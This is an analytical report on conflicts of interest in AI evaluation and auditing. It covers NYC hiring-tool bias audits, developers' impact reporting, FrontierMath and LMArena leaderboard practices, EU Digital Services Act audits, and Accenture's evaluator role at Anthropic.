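The audit required by the New York law does not cover age, disability or pregnancy. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) cite research finding that industry lobbying helped keep the law focused on race and sex. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports, and almost all covered only the groups the law lists. Auditors can do more when a client wants it. The audit firm Eticas has a broader method for finding bias, but *What we learned while automating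 bias detection in AI hiring systems*, by its founder and lead data scientist (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), describes building a tool that tailors this method to the law's requirements.

Employers and auditors also have some freedom to choose which data an audit uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that an audit can leave out particular periods if the choice is disclosed. Employers can also pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool. As a result, an employer may post an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data.

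### The employer decides whether the law applies

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules apply the law to a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one of them needs an audit. In practice, each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool.

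Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

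These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the rules. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful. The researchers contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

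Some employers may also have paid for an audit and kept it private. In a companion study, several audit-industry workers said that clients had done this. Workers also said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, have impact ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were that low. Wright and colleagues put the highest possible fine for breaking the audit law at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. A company with a bad result may therefore be safer breaking the law than publishing evidence that could help someone sue it.

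Some bad results still become public despite the fear of lawsuits. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits in the larger collection. This figure differs less from the earlier count than it seems to, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

Missing data may hide further disparities. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose half of the men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.9. If the tool also assessed 20 people of unknown sex, and all were women it rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120 and the ratio would fall to 0.75. When Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case assumption for each group in turn, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as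 the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

### Official reviews of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but a candidate who never learns that a tool screened her application has no reason to file one.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". As DLA Piper recounts, the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department. The Comptroller said in a newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble spotting violations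 when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement could raise the number of posted audits and correct errors in them, but it would not add age or disability to what auditors must measure.

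The law has had some effect even without penalties. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using automated tools because of it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York City jobs. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly the people who replaced the software decided, and no law requires an audit of those people.

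In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), CDT uses Local Law 144 as a warning for newer proposals. It argues that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. It also argues that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most or protect AI companies more than the public.

### How a narrow pass becomes broad approval

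The law requires selection rates, and even good rates fall well short of proving that hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Some news outlets wrote when the law took effect that companies would have to prove this.

Vendors have also overstated their results. Gerchick and colleagues found one vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. Another audit contained only artificial test data, and its dashboard labelled every result "clear" in green. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

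An audit can be flawless and still leave a large risk of harm from what it didn't test. Suppose a hiring tool has a one-in-five chance of discriminating on each of five traits: sex, race, age, disability and pregnancy. If the five chances are independent, the tool has a 67 per cent chance of discriminating on at least one. An audit that correctly clears it on sex and race lowers that chance to 49 per cent. That result is useful to an employer, but an employer who treats it as proof of fairness will be wrong about half the time.

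Readers easily make this mistake because a summary lists what the auditor tested but seldom what went untested. The vendor has little reason to correct them, since a claim of general fairness sells more software than a table of ratios for two traits. An older applicant would have to read the audit closely to notice that it does not cover age.

### What developers report about general-purpose models

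No comparable law makes the developers of general-purpose models publish bias ratios. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They checked whether these covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

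The researchers scored each subject from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers averaged 0.77 when reporting on their own models, and outside evaluators averaged 2.64. The gap is partly due to the search method, because the researchers looked specifically for outside studies of these subjects. Still, it shows that others sometimes measure harms that a developer ignores. Academics and nonprofits did much of the work on bias and unequal performance.

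Outsiders cannot easily fill every gap, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used, or how many workers in which countries labelled its data. Only about 8 per cent of the developers' release reports mentioned those workers' conditions, and almost no outside studies examined them.

The average scores for models released in the third quarter of each year show how developers' reporting changed.

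| Quarter | Models released | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Labelling and moderation work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Q3 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Q3 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Q3 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on both bias and environmental costs has declined. The decline is much clearer for environmental costs, because the bias score recovered in the last quarter studied. Different companies release models in different quarters, which affects the averages, but the researchers also found declines within single companies. Meta, for example, reported bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent release in the sample.

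The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One from a for-profit company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This is close to the rule in the worked example. Another said companies kept quiet about the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Interviewees said sensitive content gets more attention partly because companies fear for their reputations. A chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker at once in a way that a badly paid data labeller does not, because few customers will hear about the labeller.

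The scores cover only what developers published, so a company that tested for bias and kept the result private would get a zero. They also leave out effects on society as a whole, such as greater inequality or a loss of trust.

Profit does not explain all of the gap. In reports released with a model, companies and nonprofit developers both averaged 0.56, academic developers 0.77 and government developers 0.36. Nonprofits and academics did report more on environmental costs. One interviewee suggested that nonprofits evaluate less widely because they have fewer resources. These nonprofits were also reporting on their own models and could suffer from a bad result, so the scores are better evidence of the effect of profit than of the effect of self-assessment.

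### Buyers, insurers and courts

A developer will measure harm to outsiders if it expects to pay for enough of that harm. In the worked example, the bias test becomes worth buying once the developer must pay for about 12 per cent of the harm to others that the test could prevent. For a test of effects on people who never use the product, the share is about 24 per cent.

Employers that buy hiring software have a reason to ask about bias, because rejected applicants may sue them. An insurer that covers such claims would also want to know the risk. Courts may make vendors pay some of the cost directly. In *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, Mills (2026) describes *Mobley v. Workday* as a test of whether vendors can face discrimination claims, and *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* as a test of whether consumer-report laws apply to AI scores of candidates. But Mills also mentions the argument,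 made in a June 2026 federal memo, that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. If regulators follow the memo, companies will have less reason to check their impact ratios.

Legal liability works best when victims can identify who harmed them. A rejected applicant knows which company turned her down, even if she does not know which software it used. Someone who loses money to a fake job offer may never learn that AI wrote it, let alone which company's model the scammer used, so the model's developer could expect to pay for almost none of that harm.

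Liability can also discourage measurement. Suppose publishing the bias result would add $100,000 a year in expected legal costs because claimants could use the figures in court. The test would then be worth buying only if the developer bore at least about 26 per cent of the harm to others, instead of 12 per cent. One way to avoid these legal costs is to test in private. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged" review of their bias audits, meaning one that legal confidentiality can protect. Such a review may help applicants by leading an employer to fix a biased tool, but governments and the public learn nothing from it.

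### Harms that are hard to measure, and money from donors

Reuel and colleagues attribute some gaps to a lack of reliable methods, especially for privacy and for the conditions of labelling and moderation work. One interviewee said that designing new frameworks was "incredibly time consuming". A well-meaning developer under no commercial pressure would face the same problem.

Developers published environmental information in earlier years, so difficulty does not explain why they now report less of it. For other harms, difficulty is hard to separate from lack of incentive, because methods improve when somebody pays to develop them. If developers had spent as much on studying labelling work as on testing whether models write good code, it might seem easier to study today.

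Donors complicate the argument further, because charities have paid for much work on catastrophic AI risk, a harm that would fall mostly on outsiders. When Reuel and colleagues gathered their sources, they left out cooperative evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute because these focused on subjects such as biosecurity. This choice of scope doesn't show where the money goes, but it fits the complaint by Kalkar and colleagues that everyday harms get less attention than catastrophic ones. A donor who fears an engineered pandemic will pay to test for that risk, but testing for a harm such as bias against older applicants still needs a separate funder.

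Commercial funding is therefore only one cause of the gap, and replacing it with public money would not settle who sets the agenda. Adan and colleagues found that even in joint tests by government institutes, some members set the agenda and others worked within it. Academic researchers have preferences too. The outside studies that Reuel and colleagues collected concentrated on well-known American and Chinese models, so if a less popular model harms people, it may be that nobody, including its developer, has examined it.

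## Benchmarks and leaderboards funded by AI companies

Buyers, investors and officials often compare well-known models by their scores on public tests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models by score.

A business choosing between two chatbots may pick the higher-ranked one because testing both on its own work would take time. Developers know this, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their LMArena leaderboard rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* notes that the ranking also influences funding. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco observe in Issues in Science and Technology that scores also appeal to regulators, who want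 definite thresholds.

A developer that helps pay for a test can gain from it even if nobody falsifies a score. It may see the questions early and train its model on similar ones, or test several versions of the model in private and choose which score to publish. It may also steer the test towards subjects its models do well in.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at its core and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, but would receive only the questions for 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone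 else.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the sponsor, because its contract did not let it do that without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI gave permission shortly before presenting its o3 model and the model's FrontierMath score in December. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them. For the first weeks, readers of o3's score therefore could not know that OpenAI held most of the answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the sponsor either, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying.

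OpenAI may have gained nothing from its access. Epoch AI said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, according to a reply in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. An OpenAI researcher also said the company had not used the benchmark to guide o3's development, but outsiders cannot check either statement.

The 50 held-out problems offer a better test. Suppose an OpenAI model solves 40 per cent of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, but only 20 per cent of the other 50. If the two sets are equally difficult, that gap suggests that having the solutions helped. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a small advantage. For a model that solves about 30 per cent overall, luck could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points. OpenAI also has the held-out questions, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

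Epoch AI promised to publish information about industry funding and data access, and to give it to future contributors before they take part. Ownership of the problems did not change, and OpenAI commissioned another, harder set. In a January 2026 dataset, Our World in Data lists 350 FrontierMath problems and notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of them.

### How developers tested models on LMArena

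LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them. Visitors write their own questions, so there is no answer key to leak, but a developer can still learn what kinds of answers the voters like.

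In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 matches from the live site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models that developers were testing under false names. They found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from a university. Developers could see how each version scored and did not have to release it.

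Large developers also received far more data from the site. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of visitors' requests, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together got about 30 per cent. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's matches, compared with a maximum of 3.3 per cent for a model from Reka, a start-up.

Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model with different amounts of LMArena data, then tested them on 500 difficult requests from LMArena, using another AI model as the judge. The version with no LMArena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons with a Llama model, and the version with the most won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. The extra data seems to have improved the model on LMArena's kind of question but not more generally.

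LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this experiment involved no human voters, so it could not show how much a model would gain on the live site. They also denied favouring large companies, writing that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed and that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

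Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, a developer whose models LMArena ranks. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show Cohere's model too rarely. They disclose this interest. LMArena also had an interest in protecting its reputation.

### Why the best of many attempts scores too high

Suppose a developer enters the same model 27 times under different names. Every vote is honest, but each entry's score depends partly on which visitors happen to judge it. With 3,000 votes per entry, luck might typically move a score about 6 points up or down. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will be 12 points too high on average.

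In general, the expected error is s × m, where s is the typical error in one score (6 points) and m is the average highest value among a given number of random draws from a standard bell curve (about 2 for 27 draws).

The last column of the table compares the developer with a rival that has an equally good model but only one entry. When the developer has 27 entries, each of the 28 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the developer beats its rival 27 times out of 28.

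| Private attempts | Average error in the published score | Chance of beating an equally good rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 3 points | 67% |
| 10 | 9 points | 91% |
| 27 | 12 points | 96% |
| 50 | 13 points | 98% |

A 12-point difference means winning about 52 per cent of votes instead of 50, which a user would hardly notice, but it can still change a model's rank. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected that the two scores were within each other's margin of error, but this also means that chance alone was enough to move a model past four competitors.

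The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena said such numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is close to the table's figure.

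LMArena added that the error shrinks as new votes arrive. If the early votes still count, and 3,000 of them raised a model's score by 12 points by chance, another 2,000 votes would cut the error to about 7 points.

Private versions may also differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, argues that picking a truly better version is fine because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version voters like best may not be the most useful. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the leaderboard, and when asked for the time, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also checked 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. The company sells human feedback to AI developers and competes with LMArena for their money, so it also has an interest in the dispute.

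Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so their study does not show how much Meta gained. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) offers a way to judge a published lead without those scores, by calculating how many hidden attempts would make the lead statistically unconvincing.

Extra attempts raise the chance of a lucky score less when the attempts are similar. Versions of one model tend to fail the same questions on a fixed benchmark, so their scores rise and fall together. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related versions warrant as much caution as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

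They also checked 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant, even if there had been no hidden attempts. Many small differences in rank are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, regardless of who funds the leaderboard.

### LMArena's new rules and new customers

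In a May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) confirmed that every developer may test several unreleased versions of a model. If a developer tests more than 10 at once, the released model's score is labeled "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July 2025, all the votes behind the leaderboard.

The policy left out the first recommendation by Singh and colleagues, to publish every score, including those of unreleased versions. LMArena still reports the scores of unreleased versions only to the developer. LMArena's operators had earlier defended their practice by saying that they publish only the released model's score. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that this answer ignored cherry-picking, in which a company releases whichever version scored highest.

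LMArena has since become a business whose customers include companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other firms. OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to refine their models, according to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*. Its annualised revenue grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion and released an "Alignment Index" meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

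LMArena's position resembles that of credit-rating agencies that charge the companies they rate. An important safeguard is that the public casts the votes and anyone with the published data can recalculate the ranking, so LMArena could not easily raise a customer's score without someone noticing. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, calls the platform "free and independent" in *$100M in eight months*.

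The safeguard does not cover what customers learn in private. A developer that buys a detailed analysis of voters' preferences can train its next model to suit them and earn a higher score from real votes. Researchers could look for such an advantage by comparing how customers and non-customers rank on LMArena and on a leaderboard that takes no money from developers.

Other leaderboards are adopting the same business model. One is Design Arena, a newer site that raised $7.9 million in August 2026. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that the site earns most of its revenue by selling private evaluations and preference data to AI developers.

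### When a measure becomes a target

Developers would have a reason to train for an important test even if a government or charity paid for it. Gasser and his co-authors call this the "measurement trap". They draw on the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how they will be assessed work towards the measure and lose sight of its purpose. Volkswagen did this deliberately by installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. Developers can also train on a test by accident. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data.

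Comparing scores on old and new questions can help separate this problem from a conflict of interest. If every developer's models score 15 points higher on a benchmark's published questions than on new questions of equal difficulty, the whole industry has probably adapted to the test, and a different funder would not have prevented that. If only the sponsor's models show the gap, the sponsor's special access is a more likely cause.

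The two problems can also reinforce each other. Gasser and his co-authors want several evaluators with different incentives, and benchmarks that expire unless someone confirms they still measure what they should. A company that earns its income from one popular ranking has a reason to resist an expiry date.

### Why developers pay, and a public alternative

Difficult benchmarks are expensive. Epoch AI approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. Only a developer can provide its unreleased models for testing.

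Benchmark makers can accept a sponsor's money and still limit its advantage through disclosure and held-out questions. A reader who knows that OpenAI has most of FrontierMath's solutions can give more weight to the held-out problems. A reader who knows that a developer tested 27 versions can see that a 10-point lead may be luck. Regulators writing disclosure rules for evaluators could consider that the number of attempts is more useful for judging such a lead than a general statement that a company provided funding.

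Public bodies can also run tests on questions that no developer has seen. In July 2026 the American standards institute NIST launched one such programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, and will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). Outside researchers can propose a dataset and a task, so developers do not choose all the tests. For example, a consumer group could offer a collection of scam messages to see which models recognise them.

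The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomic data and events in videos, and NIST hopes to build up to hundreds of tests. NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will perform similarly on other tasks. Taking part is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can stay away.

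## Consultancies and accounting firms as AI auditors

A benchmark score measures how a model performed on a set of tasks. Customers and regulators may also want to know whether the model's developer has safeguards that work, and consultancies and accounting firms sell opinions on this. In 2024 the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) already saw a business opportunity in auditing AI, according to Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*.

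A large firm can advise an AI developer on which safeguards it needs, build or install them, certify that a product meets a published standard, and audit the company as a whole. It can also earn money by helping other businesses use the developer's products. Selling several of these services to one client creates two conflicts of interest, which need different remedies.

### Reviewing one's own work and protecting an account

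An auditor has a *self-review* conflict when it judges its own work. If a consultancy designed a developer's filter for dangerous requests and then audits it, reporting a flaw means admitting that its own design failed, and the developer might demand a refund. This conflict remains even if the audit fee is tiny and a regulator chose the auditor.

An *account-protection* conflict arises when a harsh audit could cost the auditor other business with the same client, such as Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron. The audit fee alone is therefore a poor guide to the pressure on an auditor. Suppose a firm with $400 million in yearly revenue earns $2 million from auditing a developer and $30 million from installing software for it. If only the audit fee were at risk, the firm would stand to lose 0.5 per cent of its revenue, and by the earlier formula honesty would be more profitable as long as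 the chance of exposure was above about 0.6 per cent. With both contracts at risk, it would stand to lose 8 per cent, and the chance of exposure would have to be above about 11 per cent.

A firm that never audits its own designs avoids self-review, but it would still have the $30 million software contract to protect. Banning large contracts would not prevent self-review if the firm had designed the filter for a small fee.

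The distinction is less clear with two clients. Suppose a consultancy designs safeguards for developer A for $30 million a year and audits A's rival, B. The consultancy is not reviewing its own work, and B buys nothing else from it. But if B's safeguards closely resemble the ones it sold to A, failing B would imply that A's are weak too. If they are different, a harsh report on B could please A, the bigger client. The consultancy may also hope to sell design work to B next year, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

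An independence rule that covers only an auditor's dealings with the company it audits would miss a consultancy's contract with that company's competitor. Readers of the audit could take the contract into account only if the consultancy also disclosed its work for competitors.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union has the largest working system in which technology companies must hire such firms to audit them. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have their compliance audited every year. Some of the Act's duties concern the algorithms that choose which posts and advertisements people see, though the Act is not specifically about AI. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, calls the audits an important tool for supervising the platforms.

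Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, within limits set by Article 37 of the Act. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

These limits address self-review better than account protection, because a firm can still sell the platform's owner services unrelated to the DSA. EY, for example, also audits the annual accounts of Meta and Alphabet, and Deloitte audits those of Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. The ten-year limit also lets an auditor depend on one client for a long time. In Gujarat, audits were unreliable even under old rules that set the limit at three years.

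EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The table shows who audited the eight social media platforms and three other services.

| Auditor in the first round | Services |
|---|---|
| EY | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat, Google Search |
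| KPMG | TikTok, AliExpress |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn, Booking.com |
| FTI Consulting | X |

Auditors checked the first 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. A platform can meet nearly all of these obligations and still receive a negative overall opinion. The next table gives the results from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

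| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality*, also by KPMG authors, counts 18 of the first 19 reports as negative, compared with 16 in the table. The difference may come from two reports in which the auditor gave no overall opinion.

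So auditors who depend on their clients' fees still report many failures, most of which are easy to check. In 2025, for example, 43 per cent of reports were negative on whether a platform promptly told people who reported content what it had decided and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can check this by reading the notices and their dates.

By contrast, Albert found that only one of the first 19 services, X, received a negative conclusion on its duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or civic debate. Most auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks, but seldom whether the resulting conclusions were right. The law gives no clear benchmark for judging those conclusions, so the auditors' caution does not prove that they were protecting clients. But that caution is consistent with the experiments on accountants,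 which also used cases without a clear answer.

### What researchers made of the reports

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, describes how some auditors let the platform interpret its own legal obligations. EY and Meta agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. Where the law requires Facebook to handle complaints in a "timely" way, EY's report cites Meta's own definition of 72 hours. Holznagel found no instance in which EY told Meta that one of its definitions was inadequate.

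Many auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY left out 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG left out six for TikTok. They argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel sees no legal basis for these omissions, which concern the duties on which an outside opinion would be most useful.

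The reports contain little about recommendation algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY says it gives no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram users could switch to a feed without personal profiling but could not keep it on, a problem EY's audits did not mention.

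Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* is more favourable, describing the reports as a step forward in transparency and the most comprehensive independent analysis of the platforms so far. Holznagel also found some of the disclosures useful, including the platforms' internal definitions. Solarova and Pecher (2026) note that little is known about whether the audits make platforms obey the law, and they examine what the audits did about profiling minors, explaining recommendations and targeting advertisements with sensitive data.

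### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions even on duties under investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. It also criticised X for treating its policy of limiting the reach of some posts only as a safeguard, when leaving those posts online could create risks.

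X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation. It then hired BDO, an accounting firm, for the second audit. BDO belongs to the same industry group as EY, Deloitte and KPMG, and followed the group's guidance by giving no conclusion on matters under investigation. According to KPMG, X received no negative conclusion on any individual obligation in the second audit, although the audit's overall opinion was negative because of the investigations.

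This looks like shopping for a lenient auditor, but it is only one case, and X may have had other reasons to switch. Its compliance may also have improved in some areas. Of the 19 services with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, even though 16 had received a negative overall opinion in the first round. Auditors seem to lose few clients over ordinary negative findings. FTI's findings were unusual because no other auditor had given a negative conclusion on systemic risk, and X was fighting an investigation into the same duties.

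An auditor can also become stricter, as Wikipedia's did. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round, but in the second the same auditor gave it the highest share of any service. The exact share may be misleading because the auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each verdict to every obligation in the article.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Accenture's role at Anthropic will give it much closer access to a developer than most auditors have. Anthropic says the embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 announcement that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

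The fees probably matter little to Accenture as a whole. If all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest went to Accenture over five years, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. By the formula, honesty would be more profitable if the chance of exposure was above about 0.4 per cent. The fees would be a much larger share of revenue for Faculty alone.

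Accenture's other business with Anthropic gives it a larger account to protect. The two companies set up a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude, and agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new products. Anthropic said tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use its programming tool, Claude Code, in its "largest ever deployment". If Accenture reported a serious fault in Claude, its clients might cancel projects it had sold them.

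Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in extended trading after the evaluation deal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). This suggests that investors, too, expected the relationship to be worth more to Accenture than a modest audit fee.

Accenture has some incentives to evaluate Anthropic honestly. It uses Claude heavily, so undetected faults would hurt it. It could also take its clients to OpenAI, since it announced a similar partnership with that company a week before the one with Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). But the OpenAI partnership also makes Accenture a business partner of Anthropic's main rival, much like the consultancy that works for A and audits B.

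The companies announced the business group publicly, and Anthropic presented Accenture's experience of helping businesses and governments use AI as a qualification for the evaluation work. Readers of a future evaluation may not know about these commercial ties unless the evaluation describes them.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set a stricter condition in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on the day of the Accenture announcement. They wrote that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture's arrangement appears to fail this condition. Some of the signatories lead or work for evaluators such as Transluce and METR, which could gain work if developers stopped using consultancies.

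In October, Anthropic listed Accenture, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators and gave its own criteria for the role. These include that evaluators should have expertise in frontier models, be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess. The equity rule would not cover an evaluator with a business built on selling Claude.

### From HireVue to certificates for AI agents

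A client can also misuse an auditor's work. HireVue sells software that assesses job candidates through video interviews. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, a small consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, which examined one use of the software, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found that its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias.

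Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that it did not support such a broad claim. The report had not covered the facial analysis that critics had attacked HireVue for using. The company said at the same time that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. The consultancy's findings may still have been correct for the one use it examined.

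Certificates could make such overstatement easier, because a buyer may see only a badge. In 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sets standards for AI agents and insures them, announced a joint offering. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over areas such as security, with certification under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. AIUC-1 certification includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

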